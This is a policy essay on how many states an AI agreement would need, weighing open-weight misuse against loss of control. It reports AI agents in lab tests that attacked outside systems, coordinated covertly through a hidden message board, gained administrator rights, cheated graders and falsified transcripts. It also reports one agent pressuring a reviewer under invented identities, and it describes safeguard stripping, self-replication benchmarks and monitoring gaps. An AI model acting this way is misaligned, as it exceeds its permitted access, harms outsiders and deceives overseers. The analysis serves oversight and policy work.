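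A shortage of chips may also make developers more willing to release their models openly. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* argued in 2025 that export controls had hurt Chinese companies most when they tried to run their models for customers, and that this helped explain why they released so many openly. A company without enough chips to serve its own customers can let foreign hosts with plenty of Nvidia hardware run its models instead. If this is right, the controls delay each model but give its developer another reason to release it. The delays reported in November are too recent to show which effect on misuse is larger.

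### How long a capability stays at the frontier

The table assumes that a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. It shows how long it would be before others could start training a model with the same ability, at three rates of progress. The smallest clusters would need those years plus the length of the training run to produce the model. Each figure is the logarithm of the required fall in training compute divided by the logarithm of the yearly rate.

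| Who trains it | Computation available | 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 H100s for three months | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.6 years | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 16 H100s for two years | 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 16 H100s for one week | 10²² FLOP | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3.3 years |

If 750 chips count as below the frontier, the claim that a given ability "needs frontier-scale computing" stays true of training for perhaps one to three years. A group with a small cluster would have to wait longer, possibly most of a decade. But if developers keep publishing weights as they did in 2026, an open model will have the ability after about half a year, or nearer a year if the curbs on Chinese developers work well. From then on, a user can run it on one rented machine. For misuse, the cost of training therefore protects people mainly against abilities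 that no published model has, and the decision to publish matters far more than the slow fall in that cost.

Better methods do not bring the most capable systems within a small group's reach, because they help the leaders as well. A company with 100,000 chips has 6,250 times as many as a group with 16. If both become three times as efficient, the company's advantage stays the same, and if the company also buys more chips, it grows. The small group can eventually reproduce the company's old model but never its newest. A pact that covers the largest clusters will therefore keep covering the most capable systems as long as the leaders keep advancing, which is the main physical reason for separate arrangements.

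Whether this also contains loss of control depends on what a system needs to escape. If it must outmatch the defenders of its time, the risk stays with the few companies at the frontier. If it needs only certain fixed skills, such as breaking into servers, paying for computing and copying its own weights, the risk begins to spread once the first company builds such a system. The frontier states would then have roughly the open-weight lag to bring in every other state whose developers could publish such a system.

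## How far misuse depends on open weights

The open-weight lag matters for misuse only if people who mean harm adopt open models once those are good enough. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, finds that most of the criminals discovered so far used closed models. It still urges police and policymakers to prepare now, before serious criminals routinely use capable open models.

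A treaty that only restricted the publication of weights would not affect most misuse if criminals do prefer closed models. But they may use open models just as often without anyone noticing, in which case the record is misleading and the treaty would have the right target.

### What the companies have caught

RUSI cites two company reports of AI misuse. In June 2026 Anthropic described growing use of AI models to write malware, steal login details and copy data out of victims' systems. In July OpenAI reported disrupting a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment fraud, romance fraud and impersonating law enforcement.

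Anthropic published a much longer account on 10 September, covering activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases involved work that could support biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes two of them. In one, someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research into making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. A classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers, blocked the request. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. In the other, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher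 from using its more capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones.

According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the people in all five cases were working scientists, not novices. Anthropic could not say that they intended harm, because the same research might lead to a vaccine. Many of the other cases involved states. Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude to run influence campaigns, and a Chinese municipal bureau used it to help profile activists abroad. A government bureau that lost access to open models could easily afford an alternative.

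### What the record leaves out

A closed provider can investigate suspicious requests and publish what it finds, but nobody can do this for a model running on a private computer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes this point about the biological cases, which came to light partly because Anthropic runs Claude itself. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that the company called them its "most notable and novel" cases and said they weren't typical misuse.

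This difference in visibility could account for the whole imbalance. As an invented example, suppose that out of 10,000 criminal users, 8,000 run open models and 2,000 use closed services. Suppose also that companies catch one in 20 of those using closed services, while investigators catch one in 500 of those running open models. The record would then contain 100 closed cases and 16 open ones. Closed models would make up 86% of documented misuse but only 20% of actual misuse. A count of published cases therefore can't settle which kind of model criminals use more.

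Over 293 days, the cybersecurity companies SentinelOne and Censys studied open models that people had set up on internet-accessible computers with Ollama, a popular program for running them. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says they found hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the safeguards. The companies could read the owner's standing instructions for about a quarter of the models they studied, and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harmful activity.

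That comes to about 1.9% of all the models observed (0.25 × 7.5%), though the share may be higher or lower among the models whose instructions couldn't be read. The study also missed computers kept off the public internet, an obvious precaution for a criminal. But an instruction that could enable harm is not evidence that anyone committed a crime. The study shows that unmonitored models with suspicious instructions exist in some numbers, but not how much damage they do.

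It also found that hackers can get computing for less than the rental price by taking over poorly protected computers on which other people run open models. They can use these computers to produce spam, phishing messages or disinformation. The rental prices calculated earlier are therefore no barrier to someone who can break into one.

Some evidence suggests that the preference for closed models is partly real. The chikungunya request reached Claude through an intermediary platform that bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude refused a request, the platform automatically passed it to other models with looser safeguards. Its operator evidently thought Claude was worth the trouble of evading the restrictions, even with those other models available. Convenience probably matters too, since a scammer who wants fluent messages can open an account in minutes. Price is a weaker explanation,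 because criminals can buy access to leading open models by the request from commercial hosts instead of renting hardware.

Better evidence would come from cases that investigators discover without a developer's help. Police who seize a suspect's computer can often find out which model he used, whoever made it. If they found that most suspects used only closed services even after open models had caught up, that would show a real preference for closed services.

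Criminals' reliance on closed models may not last. Uren describes an attacker who gave Claude vague, unskilled instructions and left it to supply much of the plan and the technical work. The attacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were no longer frontier models by June 2026. Uren thinks the attacker could by then have automated as much with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on the user's own machine. The documented cases of ordinary hacking therefore mostly show which models criminals chose when open models were worse.

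### How well safeguards survive release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, copies of the model keep the refusals it learned in training but have no classifiers unless the people running the copies install some.

The safeguards on open models can be removed quickly. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested open models from Meta and Google whose safeguards had been removed. The Irish Times reprinted the results in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, and the altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to answer. Google called this a known technical challenge for open models, and Meta did not comment, according to *Enkla verktyg tar bort chattbotarnas restriktioner*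 in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS.

Most users don't need to remove a model's refusals themselves, because they can download a model that someone else has altered. The maker of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He has an interest in reporting large numbers, and the number of downloads doesn't measure the number of users, let alone criminal users. But a search of Hugging Face in autumn 2026 found more than 8,000 models labelled as having had their refusals removed.

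Developers would like to train safeguards that survive tampering, but the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that users can undo current attempts in minutes. It also discusses hidden marks in a model's weights, which would help investigators trace an altered copy to its source. A determined person can get around these marks too, and the marks would help only after someone had found a copy.

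Commercial hosts of open models could still use classifiers to screen what customers do with them. RUSI reviewed the public documentation of five prominent hosts and found that none described a compulsory classifier on every request and answer. The hosts generally let customers decide whether to add one. They may have safeguards they don't publish, but a customer turned away by one host could use the same model through another.

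Closed models are not secure either. Technically skilled groups have bypassed the safeguards of the most advanced ones. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports poor results from a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, tested major closed and open models on terrorist misuse. But when the developer of a closed model learns of a successful bypass, it can repair the model for everybody at once. In September 2026, Mindgard, a security company, got Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 to produce instructions for weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot, but Moonshot could not repair the copies that people already had.

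Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more capable. The Combating Terrorism Center separates a model's capability, which sets the upper limit of the threat, from its willingness to help. The tests with Alice measured willingness. An altered model may answer a question about a toxin incorrectly, or with information also found in a library book, and neither answer would bring an attacker closer to a weapon.

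### A laboratory test of what novices gain

The best evidence on capability comes from a laboratory experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble building a virus, in this case a harmless one, from its genetic sequence.

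The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

On some smaller measures, the group with AI models did better. About 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also further ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it.

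For the core sequence alone, the same model gives a factor of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. With the internet alone, 6.6% of novices succeeded, or 66 out of 1,000. At that factor, about 87 out of 1,000 would succeed with AI models. The interval runs from about 46 to 155, so more than four in five would fail even at the top of the range.

The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Real attackers would face work that the participants were spared, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But they could take longer than eight weeks and study at home, which the trial forbade.

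All the models in the trial were closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But the researchers had the safety classifiers switched off, so the participants had roughly what an open model of equal ability would give them. Given the usual lag between closed and open models, open models of that ability were probably free to download by early 2026, although the lag may be different in biology. If they were, the trial is a fair guide to what a novice could have got from an open model at that time.

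The result is a much weaker guide to the models of late 2026. Some of the obstacles were faults in the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer systems may have corrected much of this, and Hong and colleagues mention a specialised biology tool that already makes fewer such errors. Other obstacles came from the participants' limited skill in handling and observing the materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows how to handle a dish of cells. A more knowledgeable chatbot would help less with that. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

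The trial's result also does not extend to people with laboratory experience. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which most of the novices could not do. The scientists in Anthropic's cases had these skills, so they may have gained more from a model than the trial suggests. A skilled person whom Claude refuses is also the kind of user who could benefit most from a capable open model.

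### Forecasts about attacks that haven't happened

Most evidence on open models concerns what people could do with them, so researchers have turned to forecasting. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to the first large cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack carried out with AI. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the attack may occur. Such predictions are useful here because they could later be proved wrong. An investigation of a real attack could establish whether the attackers used a closed service or a downloaded model, and whether a provider had any chance to notice them.

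*Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (UNIDIR, 2025) started a project at the United Nations' disarmament research institute to map how malicious actors could acquire AI capabilities and then find suitable responses. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study from the same institute, treats the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors as a growing risk that policy has not yet caught up with. The concern is reasonable, but it is about where the risk is heading, and it is consistent with a record of misuse in which closed models still predominate.

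*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), expects the effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. If that is right, much of the harm requires only modest AI capabilities. A small open-weight model can already write and translate propaganda, so a treaty on future releases would come too late to prevent that use.

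### What open weights add

How much control remains over a person misusing a model depends on where the model runs.

| Where the person uses the model | Who can see the requests | Can anyone ban the person? | Can anyone withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed service | The developer | Yes, though the person may return under another name | Yes |
| An open model on a commercial host | The host, if it looks | Yes, but only from that host | Only from that host |
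| An open model on the person's own machine | Nobody else | No | No |

Developers of closed models do use these powers. Anthropic banned the accounts in its biological cases and shared its findings with governments and other companies where it thought this appropriate. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5. No government could cut off access to a model that people had already downloaded.

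However, bans don't always keep users out. After Anthropic banned the operator of the platform behind the chikungunya request, the operator came back with new identities and kept using resellers to reach AI models. Bans therefore make misuse harder but don't end it. They are still useful because the company has another chance to detect banned users each time they return.

An agreement that covered only the release of open weights would miss most of the misuse on record. To cover it, states would also have to require closed services to watch for dangerous requests, check who their customers are and warn other providers about people they have banned. The companies with the most capable closed services work in a few states, largely the same ones that an agreement on loss of control would need. Misuse of the newest abilities is therefore a problem for a small group of states at first, which the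 simple hypothesis leaves out. It becomes a problem for many more when an open model catches up. The SentinelOne and Censys study gives an idea of how many, since about 30% of the computers in it were in China, 20% were in the United States and the other half were in other countries.

Restrictions on release would still matter because they determine how long monitoring by closed services remains useful. Anthropic's classifiers kept the bird flu researcher away from its stronger models. Once a developer publishes an equally strong open model, a refused researcher can download it and continue the work unobserved. Until then, attempts on closed services give some warning of what people will try with open ones, which defenders could use during the adaptation buffer if companies shared it quickly.

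A clause on release would also have to require testers to remove a model's refusals before measuring what it can do. A model that refuses every dangerous request before publication may answer them all a few minutes afterward, once someone removes its refusals. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* suggests that even these tests may be better for flagging dangerous models than for confirming that a model is safe.

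## Where control of AI agents has failed so far

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that agents had attacked outsiders' computers during tests of what models can do without their safeguards. The simple hypothesis predicts such failures at the few organisations that can train the most capable systems or run them on a large scale. Leading developers trained all the models involved, but most of the attacks needed only a few agents, and some came from tests at AISI, which trains no frontier models.

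### Three failures in hacking tests

The largest failure began at OpenAI. In May and June the company was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but some found ways to leave each other messages on a shared internal server and to reach the internet through it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw signs of both in late May. In early July the agents' activity disabled the server. The security team rebuilt it and let hacking tests resume, but the leaders handling the problem didn't know about the messages or understand what they meant.

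A new test on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them used a new message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The three spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and didn't check the company's own report.

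Many of these agents had tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already got their answers by cheating, but they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had done it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and the attack did not improve their scores.

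The attack faded before OpenAI noticed it. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators. Other agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator rights over a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the tests after a security alert on 19 July, and a day later it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. It then quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

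OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. The agents were using a test environment supplied by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly believed that the environment had no internet access. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and carried on after recognising that the target was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real.

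AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to measure what they could do with it. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* adds that a private cybersecurity tester also disclosed that models had exploited parts of the open internet.

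| Who ran the agents | Whose computers they started from | How many took part | Who noticed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the break-in; OpenAI later traced it | OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the main model's weights |
| Anthropic | Irregular's | Six of 141,006 runs | Anthropic, when it searched its records | Anthropic halted its hacking tests and began contacting the three organisations |
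| AISI | AISI's | Ten of 122 runs | AISI's security team | AISI stopped every run within about an hour |

### How far these cases support the hypothesis

None of these cases was an irreversible loss of control, though OpenAI's comes closest to meeting the broader definition. Its agents evaded restrictions for weeks, and some copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, which nobody can reliably undo. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they had no internet access and then asked them to attack something. AISI emphasises that no agent broke out of its sandbox.

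AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These numbers are small and come from one set of tasks, but they fit the view that failures of this kind appear first in a few leading models.

The evidence on serving doesn't support it. Most of the actions that AISI recorded came from one sustained effort by one agent, and Anthropic's cases involved six runs. Even the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board didn't necessarily need a huge data centre, since by the earlier estimates for Kimi K3, that many copies of an open model would need about 60 to 600 B200 chips.

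The cases also come from organisations that keep records, search them and publish what they find. Claude attacked three organisations. Anthropic had contacted two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face noticed its intruders but couldn't identify them. The company wrote, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it did not know whether the attacker was using a hosted or an open-weight model. If OpenAI hadn't traced the attack to its own test, Hugging Face might still be treating it as a crime by an unknown person.

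An open model that escaped a careless owner's control would probably also look like a criminal attack. The victim would see a break-in, and an owner who kept no logs would have nothing to report. Some attacks that investigators have attributed to criminals could therefore be failures of control. Nobody knows whether any were, so the absence of open models from the known failures is only weak evidence that they are easier to control.

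All three organisations were also running hacking tests with some safeguards off, so it's hard to say how often agents would misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic found a problem in about one run in 23,500 and AISI in one in 12. These rates aren't comparable, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, while Anthropic had meant to keep its agents offline. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

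After the attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model would break into computer systems during the same test. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. This is reassuring about closed services but less so about open models, because anyone who downloads the weights has to supply those protections themselves. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the open model GLM-5.2 would help agents develop cyberattacks even with its own safeguards.

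### How much warning the cases gave

The case for separate arrangements assumes that developers will recognise warning signs while open models are still behind. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. Eight weeks passed between an agent's first unauthorised internet access, on 26 May, and OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July. If open models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, as AISI estimates, the delay used up between a quarter and nearly half of that lead.

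OpenAI could have noticed sooner with methods it already had. It was using automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in many other training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying what the agents had done.

Agents may also learn to falsify the records that investigators depend on. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, always on a small scale. Where the agents gave a reason, they were trying to deceive the scoring program, not people. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. If agents get better at altering records, later failures could be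 much harder to reconstruct.

### Whether an escaped system could copy itself

OpenAI was able to end the July incident because it controlled the computers the agents depended on. Ending the incident would have been much harder if the model had set up working copies of itself elsewhere.

AISI uses a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills this would take. The tasks include passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI found that on 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025.

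AISI points out that high scores on separate tasks don't show that a model can do the whole job. The 11 tests cover four stages: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, starting a copy on it and keeping that copy running. If a model had an independent 60% chance at each stage, it would complete all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴ = 0.13). At 90% a stage, it would succeed 66% of the time. This is an illustration, since a real agent could retry a failed stage and a defender could interrupt one. But it shows how moderate progress at each stage could greatly increase the chance of completing all four.

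AISI judged that the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. One reason, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, is that they struggled to get and keep access to new computers. AISI also had no evidence at that time of a model trying to copy itself without being told to. These judgments are about models from 2025 and earlier, so they are weak evidence about Mythos 5 or the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

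In 2026, the American group Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could complete the whole process of breaking into another computer and starting a working copy of a model there. *Language models can autonomously hack* reports that Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, succeeded in 6–19% of attempts. The newer Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33%, although it is less than a quarter of the size and runs on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. A successful copy could then attack another computer and make further copies.

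The self-replication test was easier than escaping in the real world because the researchers had deliberately put security flaws in the target computers, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). They also told the agents to copy themselves, so the test measured ability, not whether a model would try it on its own. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI escaping human control.

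Public institutes have tested open models on hacking, but none appears to have published a 2026 test of whether those models can copy themselves. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on individual hacking skills and on longer attacks against simulated networks. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, reports results for Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

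### A leading system inside a large data centre

If a company's newest research model started working against the company's staff, it would already have many powerful chips and might have access to the company's code. To do serious harm, it would have to avoid the company's monitors or act faster than staff could respond. To survive discovery, it would also have to copy its weights to other suitable computers or stop the staff from shutting it down.

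The July incident shows that agents can get surprisingly far with the first part. They worked against OpenAI's restrictions for days without anyone stopping them and took over part of its research network. But they were trying to pass a test, not to survive. They also depended on runs that OpenAI had started, so the attack on Hugging Face weakened when those runs ended. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any copy of the weights leaving the company, and Anthropic says none of its models tried to copy itself out.

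There is good evidence that a leading AI system can evade its developer for a while, but not that it can survive a determined attempt to shut it down. A more capable successor might do better, especially if its developer relied on it to guard the network. The potential harm is very large because the system could be more capable than anything defenders have, but one company could stop it if the company noticed in time.

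### Many copies of a weaker open model

In a less dramatic scenario, thousands of small firms and hobbyists leave agents running on the same open model, with access to email, bank accounts and servers. Few of these users keep logs. Some of the agents begin attacking other computers to finish their tasks, and a few set up copies that keep running after their owners shut down the originals.

Unlike a closed model, an open model wouldn't have to steal its weights to copy itself, because they are already public. Its main difficulty would be finding computers to run on. The number of copies would grow only if each copy made more than one new copy, on average, before someone shut it down. A copy that attacks n computers and has a chance p of taking over each makes n × p new copies on average.

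At Palisade's 33% success rate, four attempts per copy would produce more than one new copy on average (4 × 0.33 = 1.32). But most real computers have neither a flaw the model can exploit nor a chip that can run it. If, hypothetically, one in 1,000 had both, each copy would have to try more than 3,000 computers to replace itself (1 ÷ (0.33 × 0.001) = 3,030). Defenders would have a good chance of noticing that many attempts, and they could lower the success rate by repairing flaws. A larger model might succeed more often, but fewer computers could run it, since a single copy of Kimi K3 needs about 16 high-memory chips.

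The copies could do more damage if they worked together. The agents in OpenAI's test divided up work and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In AISI's test, an agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so agents on separate owners' computers might be able to cooperate without a shared private server. But the agents in these tests were leading closed models working on the same or similar tasks. OpenAI thinks the cooperation came from training its agents to work in teams, and a weaker model without that training might not cooperate as well.

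Kimi K3 probably couldn't have matched the attack on Hugging Face. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that testers judged it able to attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it and gave it initial access. But OpenAI expects open models to match its July agents soon. If open models follow their usual lag on cyber tasks, counted from July, they would do so between November 2026 and February 2027. It could take somewhat longer, because the main model in the attack was never publicly released. After that, a group of poorly supervised open models could plausibly do as much damage as OpenAI's agents did.

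A leading system is still more likely to cause a global disaster than copies of a weaker open model. The copies would face defenders with better models and far more computing power, and they would have to keep finding computers to run on. But they could cause serious harm for a long time, because nobody could switch them all off and most owners of those computers wouldn't know their machines were involved.

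A leading system might also use open models. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the closed models in Palisade's test couldn't access their own weights, so the researchers had them set up copies of Qwen. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, up from about 5% for Opus 4 in May 2025. A closed system could therefore leave working agents on other people's computers without getting its own weights out of the data centre, and those agents could keep running after the company shut the original down.

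## How many states each risk requires

An AI agent that attacks computers in another country, or a published model that criminals use there, can harm a state that has kept all its promises. The number of states an agreement needs therefore depends on how their efforts combine to protect everyone. Economists have studied this question for problems such as disease control and climate change, and their answers apply to both AI risks.

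### How the efforts of states combine

Protection from a dangerous AI system is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they helped provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, as with a sea wall where each household maintains one stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. If three states contribute 9, 9 and 2 units of protection, each state gets 20 units under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule.

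The economist Scott Barrett applies these rules to relations between states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in greenhouse gases add up, so each country's cut helps a little. Eradicating a disease requires every country to take part, because the disease can spread again from the last country that has it. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* uses a missile system that could divert an asteroid as an example of a good that one country could supply for everyone.

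Hirshleifer found that people neglect a public good less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and more under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a household that neglects its stretch of the sea wall floods its own home too, whereas under the best-shot rule, a country that expects someone else to divert the asteroid can save its money. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the same pattern in experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

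This is encouraging for an AI agreement only if every participant wants the protection and can do its part. A government that doubts the danger, or expects to gain from publishing a model, has little reason to hold back. Others may be willing but unable. According to the task force's volume, the world may have eradicated smallpox only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war. Barrett adds that a treaty may be the wrong tool for a weakest-link problem, since every state has to take part and any state can refuse to sign.

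Misuse is a weakest-link problem, and so is keeping control of the most capable systems, though only among the states that host them. This differs from the simple hypothesis, under which only misuse is a weakest-link problem. If one company loses control of a system that nobody can stop, other companies' precautions don't undo the damage.

Some of the work on both risks follows the best-shot rule instead. One team could discover a reliable way to align AI, or develop a vaccine, and everyone else could use the result. This doesn't require every state to join, but someone has to pay for the work, and Hirshleifer's result suggests that states will be tempted to let others pay.

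### Suppliers, hosts and homes of misusers

Nearly every state has people who might misuse AI, but far fewer states can supply a dangerous open model or host the computing for the most capable systems.

Very few states supply abilities close to the frontier. Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* that American and Chinese laboratories develop and operate the vast majority of the world's top models. In The Wire China, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper report that Chinese companies account for 41% of the models downloaded from Hugging Face. Their examples of open models all come from the United States or China. France may also be a supplier, because the French company Mistral trains large models and publishes the weights of many of them.

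More states can supply abilities that are two or three years behind the frontier. With 750 H100s, a developer could repeat the training run of gpt-oss-120B in about 11 weeks. Gomes counts 30 countries whose public clouds offer AI chips. Some may not have 750 to spare, and many lack a team that could do the work. But a developer can also rent chips in another country, as Moonshot does. The number of supplier states could therefore be anywhere from a handful to a few dozen.

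The largest training runs take place in fewer countries. Chan writes that the most powerful AI clusters are also concentrated in the United States and China. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He projects that by 2030 a frontier training run could need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. If so, few states will be able to host one. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if larger training runs stopped bringing benefits, or if developers could spread a run across many sites.

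More states matter if the agreement also covers running models. The US rule of November 2026 on overseas computing requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. US officials evidently think these five countries could host significant computing.

| Role of the state | Which states, in late 2026 | What would change the number | Can others undo its failure? |
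|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies open models near the frontier | The United States and China, perhaps France | Developers elsewhere catch up | No, once people have copied the weights |
| Supplies open models two or three years behind | A handful to a few dozen | Training gets cheaper | No, once people have copied the weights |
| Hosts the largest training runs | Mainly the United States and China | Other states get enough chips and power | Sometimes, if the operator stops the system in time |
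| Is home to people who might misuse AI | Nearly all | Very little | Partly, if the victims have good defences |

A state that only has potential misusers can't defeat a ban on publishing models by staying outside it, but its absence matters more for defence against misuse. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Brookings collection, points out that many developing countries are more exposed to AI-enabled crime and less able to respond. In some of them, he writes, even a small group could cause disruption that spreads across borders.

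### How the number of states affects the odds

Suppose each state in an agreement has a 5% chance of failing in any year, either because a developer there publishes a dangerous model or because a company there loses control of a system. Nobody has measured this chance, so the figure is only an illustration. If the failures are independent, the chance that none of k states fails in a year is 0.95^k, which is 86% for three states and 36% for 20. For 20 states to do as well as three, each would have to reduce its yearly risk from 5% to about 0.8%.

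The same formula applies to misuse and loss of control, but the two risks differ in how many states k includes, how fast k grows, and whether anyone can reverse a failure.

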